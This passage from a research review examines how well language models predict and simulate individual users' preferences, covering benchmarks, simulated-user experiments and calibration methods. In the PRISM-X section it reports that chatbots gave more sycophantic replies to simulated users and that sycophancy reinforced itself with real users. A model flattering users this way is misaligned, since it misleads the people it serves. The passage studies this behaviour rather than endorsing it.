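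The graph network also adds single guesses to the record, but it bases them on new evidence, namely what similar people have just said. The network may be only part of the reason the full method did better than the method that got worse, since the full method also chose its respondents more carefully.

Both scores test the predicted probabilities, but either could improve because the model got better at telling people apart rather than better calibrated. The scores are also averages over individuals' answers, so they do not show whether the predicted split on each question matched the observed one. The respondents had answered every question before the experiment began, so nobody could leave or change their mind between rounds.

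### Satisfaction at each turn

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersTurnBench, which is closer to an ordinary conversation. It uses Chinese conversations in which people planned recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill, and rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers tested a language model judge on 6,474 replies rated by 90 users.

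Before judging a user's travel conversations, for example, the judge reads that user's rated conversations on the other subjects and writes a memory. The memory records how the user's scores are distributed, what the user expects from a reply, and what separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The judge then uses the memory to score each reply in the travel conversations.

Some people rate more generously than others, so Wang and colleagues tried two ways of moving the judge's scores onto the user's own scale. The mean-shift correction adds a constant:

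corrected score = judge's score + user's past average − judge's average for these conversations,

rounded to a whole number between 1 and 5. If the judge averages 4.7 and the user's past average is 4.1, every 5 becomes a 4 and every 4 becomes a 3.

The rank-based correction keeps only the order of the judge's scores. If 20% of the user's past scores were 3, 50% were 4 and 30% were 5, then the two lowest-ranked of ten replies get a 3, the next five a 4 and the top three a 5. This reproduces the user's usual spread of scores, even if the assistant has done unusually well or badly this time.

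On a subset of 20 users, the memory made the largest difference. The table shows agreement with the users' scores (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and the F1 score for detecting replies that users rated 3 or below. F1 combines the share of these low-rated replies that the judge flagged with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Judge | Agreement | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.071 | 0.046 |
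| Memory | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| Memory and mean shift | 0.339 | 0.393 |
| Memory and rank-based correction | 0.337 | 0.405 |

Even the best of these is far from reliable. Much of the gain may also come from learning how generously a user scores rather than what the user likes. Across all 90 users, the judge's scores correlated with the users' at 0.36, while a method that copied the user's score from the most similar past turn reached 0.33. But the copying method was much worse at finding turns that left the user dissatisfied, with an F1 of 0.24 compared with the judge's 0.37.

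Wang and colleagues call both corrections "calibration", but the corrections adjust scores and do not test probabilities, since the judge never outputs a probability that the user will be satisfied. The benchmark also does not show that predictions improve during a conversation, because the memory stays fixed. Both corrections use the judge's scores for all the turns in a set of conversations, including later ones, so an assistant could not apply them in this form while the user was still talking.

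To compare chatbots, Wang and colleagues have each one write a new reply at 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the judge scores it. They average the scores within each user first, so that talkative users do not dominate. Every chatbot gets the same history, so the comparison is not affected by users steering conversations in different directions. But no user saw the new replies, and each conversation stops after the new reply, so the comparison does not measure effects on later turns.

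### Preferences recorded by a working assistant

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a large Chinese AI assistant and trains a user reward model, which judges replies based on the conversation and a short profile of the user. The profile covers feedback habits, age, device type, experience with AI, life stage, region and education.

Three sources of preference data were tried. The first is requests to regenerate a reply, where the user is assumed to prefer the new reply. The second is the user's pick when the assistant offers two replies, and the third is likes and dislikes of single replies. The pick between two replies is the most direct evidence, since someone might regenerate a reply out of curiosity and find the new one no better.

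Hong and colleagues tested the reward models on 800 pairs of replies. One trained on likes and dislikes chose the preferred reply 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A Bradley–Terry model chose it 59.5% of the time when trained on regenerations and 61.4% when trained on picks. A language model that was trained on regenerations and read both replies together reached 76.9%, so the way the model compared replies mattered more than the source of its training data.

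Adding the user's profile raised accuracy to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% average of ten human annotators, who were also guessing what someone else had preferred. The gain came mostly from pairs in which one option suited the user's preferred style better, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. The profile made no difference on pairs where the preference depended on the user's present state or underlying need.

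These results measure only accuracy, although the reward model also produces a probability for each comparison. Hong and colleagues could use the same 800 pairs to check calibration by comparing those probabilities with how often users preferred each reply.

In another of their experiments, seven assistants answered the same requests with and without the user's profile, and the reward model compared the two replies. It preferred the reply written with the profile 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier conversation, 42.7% after one turn and 39.6% after four or more. Hong and colleagues suggest that the conversation already supplies much of what the profile would add.

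That would explain why a profile stops helping, but not why replies written with a profile lost most comparisons. The assistants may have used the profile poorly, since most of them wrote shorter replies when they had it, and larger cuts in length were associated with lower preference. The experiment also does not track the same users across turns, because the short and long conversations came from different users and requests.

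## Can simulated users stand in for real people in whole conversations?

Kirk and colleagues ran the PRISM-X experiment with real people and again with a GPT-4o imitation of each person to test whether simulated users write and judge as real people do.

### The experiment with people

In September 2025, almost two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned and compared four models without knowing which was which:

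- The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after fine-tuning on the PRISM ratings of all participants together.
- The personalised model had the same kind of training, plus ten learned vectors for each participant, which it reads before that person's message.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The description contained either demographic facts alone or also a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.

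The fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation, uses the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. The score of reply y to question x is

β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. Training therefore makes the replies people preferred more probable, relative to the original model, than the replies they rejected. For the personalised model, the researchers calculated this loss once with the person's own vectors and once with a generic set, then minimised a weighted average of the two.

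Each participant had four sets of conversations: one about anything, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They sent the same opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

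| Model | Best first reply | Rating, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Personalised fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning by only 1.46 points out of 100. The difference was statistically significant for ratings but not for rankings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because its training data included these participants' ratings. If people returned to the same topics, the model could have learned what suited them from the questions alone.

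Some of the benefit of fine-tuning came from longer replies. The two fine-tuned models' first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being picked by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised model's lead over the base model fell to 3.26 points and the pooled model's to 2.54. The prompted model's poor result may not apply to leading commercial assistants, because the researchers used small open models and did not optimise the prompts.

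### The simulated participants

GPT-4o then simulated each participant. Its instructions contained the person's demographics, their description of their values and their statement of how they wanted an AI to behave. In one version, it read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with all four models and then ranked them.

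The table covers 1,855 sets of conversations by 497 people, excluding those with technical errors. The correlation compares how popular the four models were in the simulated and human rankings. Kendall's tau compares each person's own ranking with the simulated one.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with overall popularity | Average Kendall's tau | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
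| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | Not applicable | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | Not applicable | 0 | 25% |

The simulated users reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly but were much less accurate about individuals. Even the individual scores overstate how well GPT-4o predicted differences between people, because they include tastes that most people share. The human data imply that giving everyone the same ranking, from the personalised model down to the prompted one, would match 59% of people's pairwise preferences, a tau of about 0.18, and identify the favourite about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings after its own conversations had a lower tau than this shared ranking and were about equally good at identifying the favourite. Reading the real conversations gave it only a small advantage. GPT-4o was at somewhat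 of a disadvantage in this comparison because it had not seen anyone's rankings of these models, but there is little evidence that it could predict how one participant's preferences differed from another's.

The human ceiling of 0.57 comes from rankings and ratings made minutes apart, and a repeat after several weeks might show less agreement. Out-of-date profiles probably don't explain GPT-4o's errors, since 92% of participants agreed that the statement they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

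When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the human ranking of the pooled and personalised models, which were nearly tied. A researcher relying on that simulation would have seen that fine-tuning helps but drawn the wrong conclusion about whether personalising it adds anything.

### Why the individual rankings went wrong

One cause was the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. When it judged the real ones, it ranked the first as best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. When it judged its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, although its instructions said that order should not affect the ranking. People had only a slight bias toward the last model, choosing it 28.6% of the time.

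This bias helps explain how the overall ranking could be right when so many individual rankings were wrong. The researchers randomised the order, so each model came first about equally often and the bias mostly cancelled out in the totals, though not for any one person. A simulated user that always chose the first conversation would pick the person's favourite only 25% of the time. Averaging rankings over several orders of the same conversations should remove much of this noise.

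GPT-4o also matched people's general preference for replies that were longer, more specific and more sycophantic (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Matching general preferences like these is enough to rank the models correctly overall.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also chose different topics from the real participants, often familiar policy debates such as universal basic income or remote work. Only the real participants brought up abortion, immigration to the United Kingdom, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users' messages were also much more alike than those of different real people. Variety fell most in the conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most.

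Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

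The chatbots in turn gave more opinionated, specific and sycophantic replies to simulated users than to real ones, so GPT-4o was judging replies that the real person would probably not have received. Tau stayed at about 0.1 even when GPT-4o was given the person's real opening message, so the choice of topic cannot be the whole explanation.

The differences also affected how conversations developed. With real people, a user message that scored one point higher for sycophancy predicted a chatbot reply that scored 0.15 points higher on the next turn. Sycophantic replies also predicted slightly more sycophantic users, so sycophancy reinforced itself. With simulated users, the chatbots had the same small effect on the user, but a more sycophantic user message predicted a less sycophantic reply (by 0.08 points). A developer who used these simulations to check whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic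 over time could therefore miss the problem.

Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a common but fairly simple method, in which an older model role-plays from a written profile. Their results do not show the limit of what simulated users can do.

### Behaviour and task success

Newer studies measure more than how realistic a simulated conversation looks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. Each person or model played an airline or retail customer with a set goal, such as booking a flight, and talked to the same AI agent.

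Four of their scores compare behaviour: how users communicate, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty and how they react to problems. Each score averages several measures of the form

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

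Another score adapts expected calibration error (ECE) to the outcomes of tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators, and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate with simulated users in bin b − success rate with people in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, and N is the total number of tasks. This version does not measure probability calibration or whether the agent succeeded on the same tasks with both kinds of user.

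GPT-4o had the lowest error, 0.096, close to the 0.081 measured between different groups of people. But it scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. So a simulator can produce realistic success rates while behaving very differently from a real customer.

The last of the six scores measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. GPT-5.1, for instance, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. Zhou and colleagues average all six scores, with ECE reversed so that higher is better. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this average, compared with 92.7 for people.

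As simulated users, most general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people but on up to 77.8% with the simulated ones, who tended to supply all the details at once and seldom complained. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

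Simulated customers may also be unable to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that in τ-bench, the benchmark Zhou and colleagues used, the standard simulated customer is told to stop only when its goal is met. In the paper's comparison of simulators with real purchases, the distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy. A success rate averaged over all customers could hide this distortion.

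### Eight dimensions of realism

The participants in that study were role-playing too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,000 real conversations in which people used chatbots for their own purposes, from job applications to health questions. Its framework, realsim, extracts the task from each conversation and has a simulated user attempt the same task. It then compares the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: the user's intent, feedback, emotion, personal disclosures, knowledge, message length, language and errors.

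The table shows total variation distances, in percentage points, for three of the seven simulators. The last row is for GPT-5.2 with a persona written to fit the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes.

| Simulator | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Personal disclosures | Words per conversation (real users: 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2, generic user | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 659 |
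| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 2,102 |

The specific persona made GPT-5.2 reveal far too much about itself and write about fourteen times as much as a real user. More detail about a person can therefore make a simulation less realistic. GPT-4o had a similar problem in PRISM-X, where it repeated phrases from its profiles.

UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages to chatbots, came closest to people on most measures, partly because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations. It did much worse on the customer-service tasks, where it scored 62.0 overall and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, so this training evidently does not teach a model to behave like a customer.

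All eight comparisons are between distributions, so they do not test whether a simulated user resembles a particular person.

### When realism and outcomes disagree

Kantharuban and Mueller tested whether more realistic simulators give better estimates of how an agent performs with people. Their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's style and behaviour. A small model turns the numbers into written instructions, and another language model uses these instructions and examples from similar conversations to simulate the user. CUE can also generate new lists of numbers to simulate users who were not in the data.

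They compared CUE with other methods on 483 of the human conversations from the customer-service study. PPol uses an automated search to improve the programs that write its personas, while RealUserSim extracts a written persona from a real conversation. The table shows results when Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the user. Detectability measures how well a judge model could tell simulated conversations from real ones. The last column measures whether the agent succeeded and failed in the same cases with simulated users as with real ones.

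| Method | Detectability (lower is better) | Error in success rate (lower is better) | Agreement on each outcome, F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| PPol | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| CUE | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

PPol's users were much harder to detect than users with no persona, but they gave a worse estimate of the agent's success rate. A persona can make a simulated user sound more human but also make the task harder, or make the user less cooperative than the real person was. CUE did best on all three measures here, but with an older Llama model, users with no persona gave better agreement on outcomes (0.50 compared with 0.46).

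CUE's score of 0.62 is also only modest evidence about individuals. The agent succeeded with about 61% of the real users. If it had succeeded with the same share of simulated users, but at random, the score would be about 0.50. CUE had also read each person's complete conversation about the task before simulating it. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore say that their results do not establish that CUE can predict a user's future behaviour.

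### Do better simulators match individuals?

Training can make simulated users much more like real users as a group, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them accurate about particular people. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) shows both results in conversations with a search system. The unmodified simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier would pick out the simulated one 88% of the time. Better prompts reduced this only to 84%. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages reduced it to 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

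Fine-tuning made the simulator better at revealing failures that real users encounter. On a set of hard questions, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those cases, the unmodified simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator. A developer testing with the unmodified simulator would have missed more than half of the failures.

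Three people also tried to pick out the real user in 30 pairs of conversations. They were right 28 to 30 times against the unmodified simulator but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Scores below the 15 or so expected from guessing suggest that the fine-tuned simulator still differed from the real users in some way that people misread. The real messages came from the organisers of a research competition, who may not write like ordinary users.

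The fine-tuned simulator was much less accurate on individual turns. The quality of its search results had a correlation of only 0.44 with the quality of the real user's results, which accounts for about 19% of the variation. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the match between simulated and real users as distributional.

Copying how a person writes does not solve this either. When Hong and colleagues gave simulators examples of user messages, their wording became more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but their explicit feedback became more accurate for only 3 of 10.

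Some recent tests compare each simulated user with the person it simulates. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) has a language model judge whether the simulated user keeps the real user's goal and explicit requirements, and whether its decisions follow the criteria that person applied. These judgements can be wrong. For a similar judge, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports that human labels agreed with the judge's choice between two simulations 80.5% of the time when its scores differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by at least three. The check excluded ties, so it does not show how the judge performs when two simulations are equally good. Both papers measure how closely a simulation resembles a conversation that has already happened, and a simulator could do well on that without predicting which of two new replies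 the person would prefer.

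## Can training make preference predictions better calibrated?

Training on people's recorded judgements can bring a model's predictions of the share of people who prefer each option closer to the real shares, but much of the improvement often comes from making the model less confident. Researchers have tried correcting a model's percentages after it gives them, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, training several reward models instead of one, and calibrating predictions separately for groups with different values. Each method fits the model to a particular set of judgements, so how well it works depends on whose judgements they were.

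### Correcting a model's percentages

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its predictions with a formula fitted to human answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a worldwide survey about science and health. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the questions and used 10% to choose its settings, which left only about ten questions for testing.

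In their example, a model predicts that people's trust in doctors and nurses splits 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, from "a lot" to "not at all", while the real split is 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The regression learns from four pairs of numbers, one for each answer: 0.6 should have been 0.25, 0.2 should have been 0.5, and so on. Suppose that many such pairs produce the rule

corrected share = 0.15 + 0.4 × predicted share.

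The corrected prediction is then 39%, 23%, 23% and 15%. (The method rescales the shares if they don't add up to 100%.) This is closer to the real split, but the two middle answers still get equal shares because the regression uses only the share that the model predicted for each answer.

Kambhatla and colleagues score predictions by earth mover's distance, converted to a scale on which 100 is a perfect match. In the example, the correction raises the score from 82 to 91. For the most powerful model in each of five families, the correction raised the average score from 64 to 85 when the researchers asked the model for a single answer five times, and from 80 to 85 when the model stated percentages. Much of the larger gain comes from correcting a crude estimate, because a model that gives the same answer five times is in effect predicting that everyone agrees. Across all models and prompts,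 the researchers report that the correction improved scores by an average of 16.3% and raised them in 94.8% of settings.

The regression needs very little data. Its error usually stopped falling after one to ten examples (each example is one group's answers to one question). With five examples, the average score was almost the same as with the full training data, and no group's average score fell by more than 2.4 points. A regression fitted to two of the surveys also improved predictions on the third in at least 85% of settings. Training the language model itself takes more data, though *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) reports a training method that reduces the real data required by 53% to 69%.

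The regression needs very few examples, which suggests that it learns little more than to make extreme predictions less extreme. Some of the scores support this. On the World Values Survey, when the prompt contained no demographic information, 25 of the 44 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, even though those models came from four families and their original scores ranged from 42.9 to 84.5. The regression most likely ignored these models' predictions. A regression that does this gives every answer the same share. In the example about doctors and nurses, equal shares would score 88, only three points below the corrected prediction. Scoring equal shares on all three surveys would show how much of the improvement depends on the language model.

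The correction also improved scores for some groups and worsened them for others. The table shows average scores on the Wellcome survey for the same five models, which stated percentages without being told whose answers to predict.

| Region | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Central America and Mexico | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
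| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Western Europe | 86.3 | 85.7 |

Without demographic information, a model makes one prediction per question for the whole world. The correction can only move that shared prediction towards some regions and away from others, so it narrows the gaps without capturing how the regions differ. One weak model, OLMo, also inflates the gains. Without it, the gain for Central Africa falls from 11.4 points to 4.1. Each group had only four to six test examples, so few of the differences for particular groups were statistically significant.

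Naming the group in the prompt did not reliably help either. It raised the average score for stated percentages from 80.1 to 81.1 before correction. Kambhatla and colleagues also tried putting five of the human examples in the prompt instead of fitting a regression to them. When the models stated percentages without being given demographic information, the two methods worked about equally well. The examples scored higher on OpinionQA (88.0 against 86.3), and the regression scored higher on the other two surveys by less than two points. The regression was much better when the models gave single answers.

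### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training the model itself can improve its judgement of which cases are divisive, which a formula applied afterwards cannot do. In *Judging with Confidence*, researchers at Google and several universities trained language models that judge pairs of replies. Given replies A and B, the judge writes the probability that a random person from the population would prefer B. After each prediction p, it receives the reward

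1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if one sampled rater preferred B and 0 if that rater preferred A. This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single judgement. The judge gets no reward if it fails to give a number.

The judge never sees the true share s of people who prefer B, but reporting it earns the highest reward on average. A fraction s of raters give a reward of 1 − (p − 1)², and the rest give 1 − p². The average works out as

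1 − s(1 − s) − (p − s)².

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when p = s. If 62% of people prefer B, a judge that reports 0.62 receives an average reward of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for reporting 0.5 and 0.620 for reporting 1. A reward for naming each rater's choice would instead be highest if the judge always chose B. The proof assumes that the model can give the right probability for every pair and that training finds the best solution.

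The researchers compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. They used the Brier reward on 50,000 pairs of replies with one label each, and ordinary supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, where the model learned to write the observed share. The single labels worked better. One label is a very noisy measure of how people divide over a pair, but its error is not biased in either direction, so the errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. Nine more labels on the same pair make its share more precise but provide no information about other subjects.

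That comparison changes both the training method and the data, so the researchers also trained one of their two models with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. That model again did worse than it did with 50,000 single labels, which supports their view that variety matters more than precise labels. For testing, they still used 1,000 pairs with ten labels each.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

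| Method | Squared error against observed shares | Agreement with the majority | ECE against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.1162 | 80.7% | 0.1285 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.0827 |
| Supervised training on shares | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.0972 |
| Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0879 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single constant, reduced squared error about four fifths as much as training with the Brier reward did. The main advantage of training, shown in the agreement column, is that the judge got better at identifying the more popular reply. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it makes a judge less confident without changing which reply it favours.

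Temperature scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but this is weak evidence that it predicts shares better. The researchers left out ties and calculated ECE against the majority's choice. As Baan and colleagues argued, a judge that reports the exact share on every pair looks underconfident when it is scored against the majority's choice. Squared error against the observed shares is more relevant, and the Brier reward did best on it. With the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the Brier reward also had the lowest ECE.

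Even the best judge was not very accurate. Its squared error was 0.0764, of which sampling noise from ten labels can account for at most 0.025. The remaining 0.05 corresponds to missing the true share by about 23 percentage points.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the replies. When Qwen stated a probability, it reached the same verdict in both orders 50% of the time before training and 90% of the time after training with the Brier reward. Some of this improvement probably comes from the training data, which included every pair in both orders.

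With a reward based on log loss, the model's best answer is also the true share, unless that share is extremely close to 0 or 1. This reward worked less well for both models. The researchers suggest that its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

### Whose preferences did the judge learn?

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, supplied the labels in that experiment, rather than people. It chose between the replies while playing one of seven characters. Six were specialists, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concise writing and an arts critic. The seventh was an "everyday user", who had four times the weight of each specialist and so cast about 40% of the votes.

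The judge therefore learned to predict the preferences of an invented population. The researchers chose its proportions, and one model supplied all its opinions. The characters also had to weigh much the same qualities, including helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, though each specialist had a different extra emphasis. They could disagree about whether a reply was too long, but they had little reason to disagree about religion or politics. Even a judge that matched their votes perfectly could be wrong about how real people's preferences differ.

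The researchers tested whether the judges could predict the majority's choice among real people, but not how people divided over each pair. On about 1,000 pairs judged by three human experts, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that training on invented votes can help predict what most people in a real group prefer.

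In another test, people compared replies from two versions of an older Gemma model to 900 prompts and preferred the earlier version 43% of the time. The closest trained judge predicted 37%, an error of 6 percentage points, while the untrained judges were off by 16 and 31 points. These figures are averages over all the prompts, so errors on particular prompts could have cancelled out. The same training method would work with labels from a random sample of people, and a test using such labels would give much stronger evidence of population calibration.

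### Using several reward models

Even when a judge predicts a 62–38 split between two replies, a chatbot trained with rewards for the more popular reply may give it nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues instead propose an ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score one reply higher, by any margin, equals the share of people who prefer that reply.

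Four reward models could represent the hundred residents who considered full expansion of the car-free streets, a compromise and current access for cars:

| Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Full expansion | Compromise | Current access |
| 0.12 | Compromise | Full expansion | Current access |
| 0.18 | Compromise | Current access | Full expansion |
| 0.20 | Current access | Compromise | Full expansion |

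The reward models that prefer full expansion to current access have a total weight of 0.62, which exactly matches the share of residents with that preference. The weights also match the residents' preferences on the other two comparisons, whereas the single set of Bradley–Terry scores was off by about six points on each. A developer could train a chatbot on each of the four reward models, then show users all four answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

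Exact calibration is rarely necessary. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble of reward models ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the share of models that rank one response above another and the share of people who do is at most ε. They prove that 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough for a population of any size.

The proof works like an opinion poll. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people into k equally weighted reward models. If a fraction p of the population prefers one reply, the share of models that score it higher estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Since this is an average over all possible samples, at least one sample must have an error no larger than it.

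An ensemble of at most 25 models can therefore reach an average squared gap of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points, and one of at most 100 can reach a gap of about 5 points. The result shows that such a small ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find it, since nobody has a complete record of even one person's preferences.

Finding an exact ensemble is hard even with perfect information. For a single question with m possible replies, an exact ensemble needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward models, which is four for three replies. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which is an open question. A fast method would also solve a known hard problem, ordering items to contradict as few of a given list of comparisons as possible. The result applies to exact matches in the worst case,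 so it does not rule out good approximations.

### Building and testing an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues build an approximate ensemble one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the share of raters who preferred each reply. For each pair, they subtract the ensemble's share from the human share and train the next model on the difference. After adding each model, they recalculate every model's weight in the ensemble.

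For example, if 62% of raters prefer full expansion and the first model prefers it too, the ensemble gives it a share of 100%. The difference of −38 points pushes the second model towards the other reply. Weights of 0.62 and 0.38 would then remove the error on this pair, but the same weights have to work for every other pair.

The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two datasets contain human judgements of chatbot replies, and a third contains human judgements of summaries. The fourth, PersonalLLM, has ratings from ten existing reward models instead of people.

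On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward model that always predicts a 100% preference for one reply. When people split 62–38, such a single model has a squared error of at least 0.38², or 0.144. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

This is an easy standard to meet when predicting what share of people prefer each option, because if 62% prefer one option in a pair, a single Bradley–Terry model can predict exactly 62%. The result is more relevant to training chatbots, where using several reward models can preserve a disagreement that maximising one score would remove.

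It is less clear that the reward models represent different opinions. For each model, the researchers selected the reply it scored highest out of a hundred replies to the same prompt. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the five selected replies they show differ in tone and emphasis, but all are cautious and fairly neutral. Using an ensemble to choose among replies cannot add a viewpoint that none of them expresses.

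A developer might also worry that the ensemble will contain a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that removing the worst outliers has a limited effect on calibration. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot, because a model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best possible model does. In one of the datasets, the majority reply got only 63% of the votes on average, so even the best model would disagree with people at least 37% of the time. If the limit were set at three times that minimum, it would exceed 100% and no model could be an outlier. If it were set closer to twice the minimum, the theorem would put almost no bound on the number of outliers.

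### Different populations with the same shares

Pairwise calibration does not recover the views of the people behind the votes. Imagine a second city whose hundred residents rank the three replies like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Full expansion | Compromise | Current access |
| 32 | Compromise | Full expansion | Current access |
| 18 | Compromise | Current access | Full expansion |
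| 20 | Current access | Full expansion | Compromise |

Every pairwise share is the same in the two cities. In each, 62 residents prefer full expansion to current access, 80 prefer the compromise to current access, and the compromise ties with full expansion. But the first choices differ. In the first city, 50 residents put full expansion first and 30 put the compromise first, while in the second, 30 put full expansion first and 50 put the compromise first.

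An ensemble fitted to pairwise votes could represent either city. If a chatbot then chose a reward model at random for each answer and gave the reply that model scored highest, it might argue for the compromise 50% of the time in a city where only 30% of people put it first.

More votes of the same kind would not help. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers would need richer data, such as full rankings or people's favourites from larger sets of replies. Other kinds of reward model also need extra information, because votes alone do not fully determine them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, gives each reply an average score and a variance, and uses coarse labels of the reply's quality to determine both.

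Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in not needing to know who cast each vote, because it avoids sorting people into fixed groups. But it also means nobody can check whether any reward model in the ensemble matches a particular person.

### Calibration within value groups

Parappan and Henao train a model to be calibrated within each value group. Their method, MC-STL, represents each text as a list of numbers and learns another list for each group. To predict a judgement, it adds the group's numbers to the text's. If the judgement belongs to several groups, it adds the average of those groups' numbers instead.

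For ratings such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the log loss on each judgement
- a penalty, based on KL divergence, for each group whose predicted shares differ from its observed shares
- a smaller penalty that keeps the groups' numbers from growing too large.

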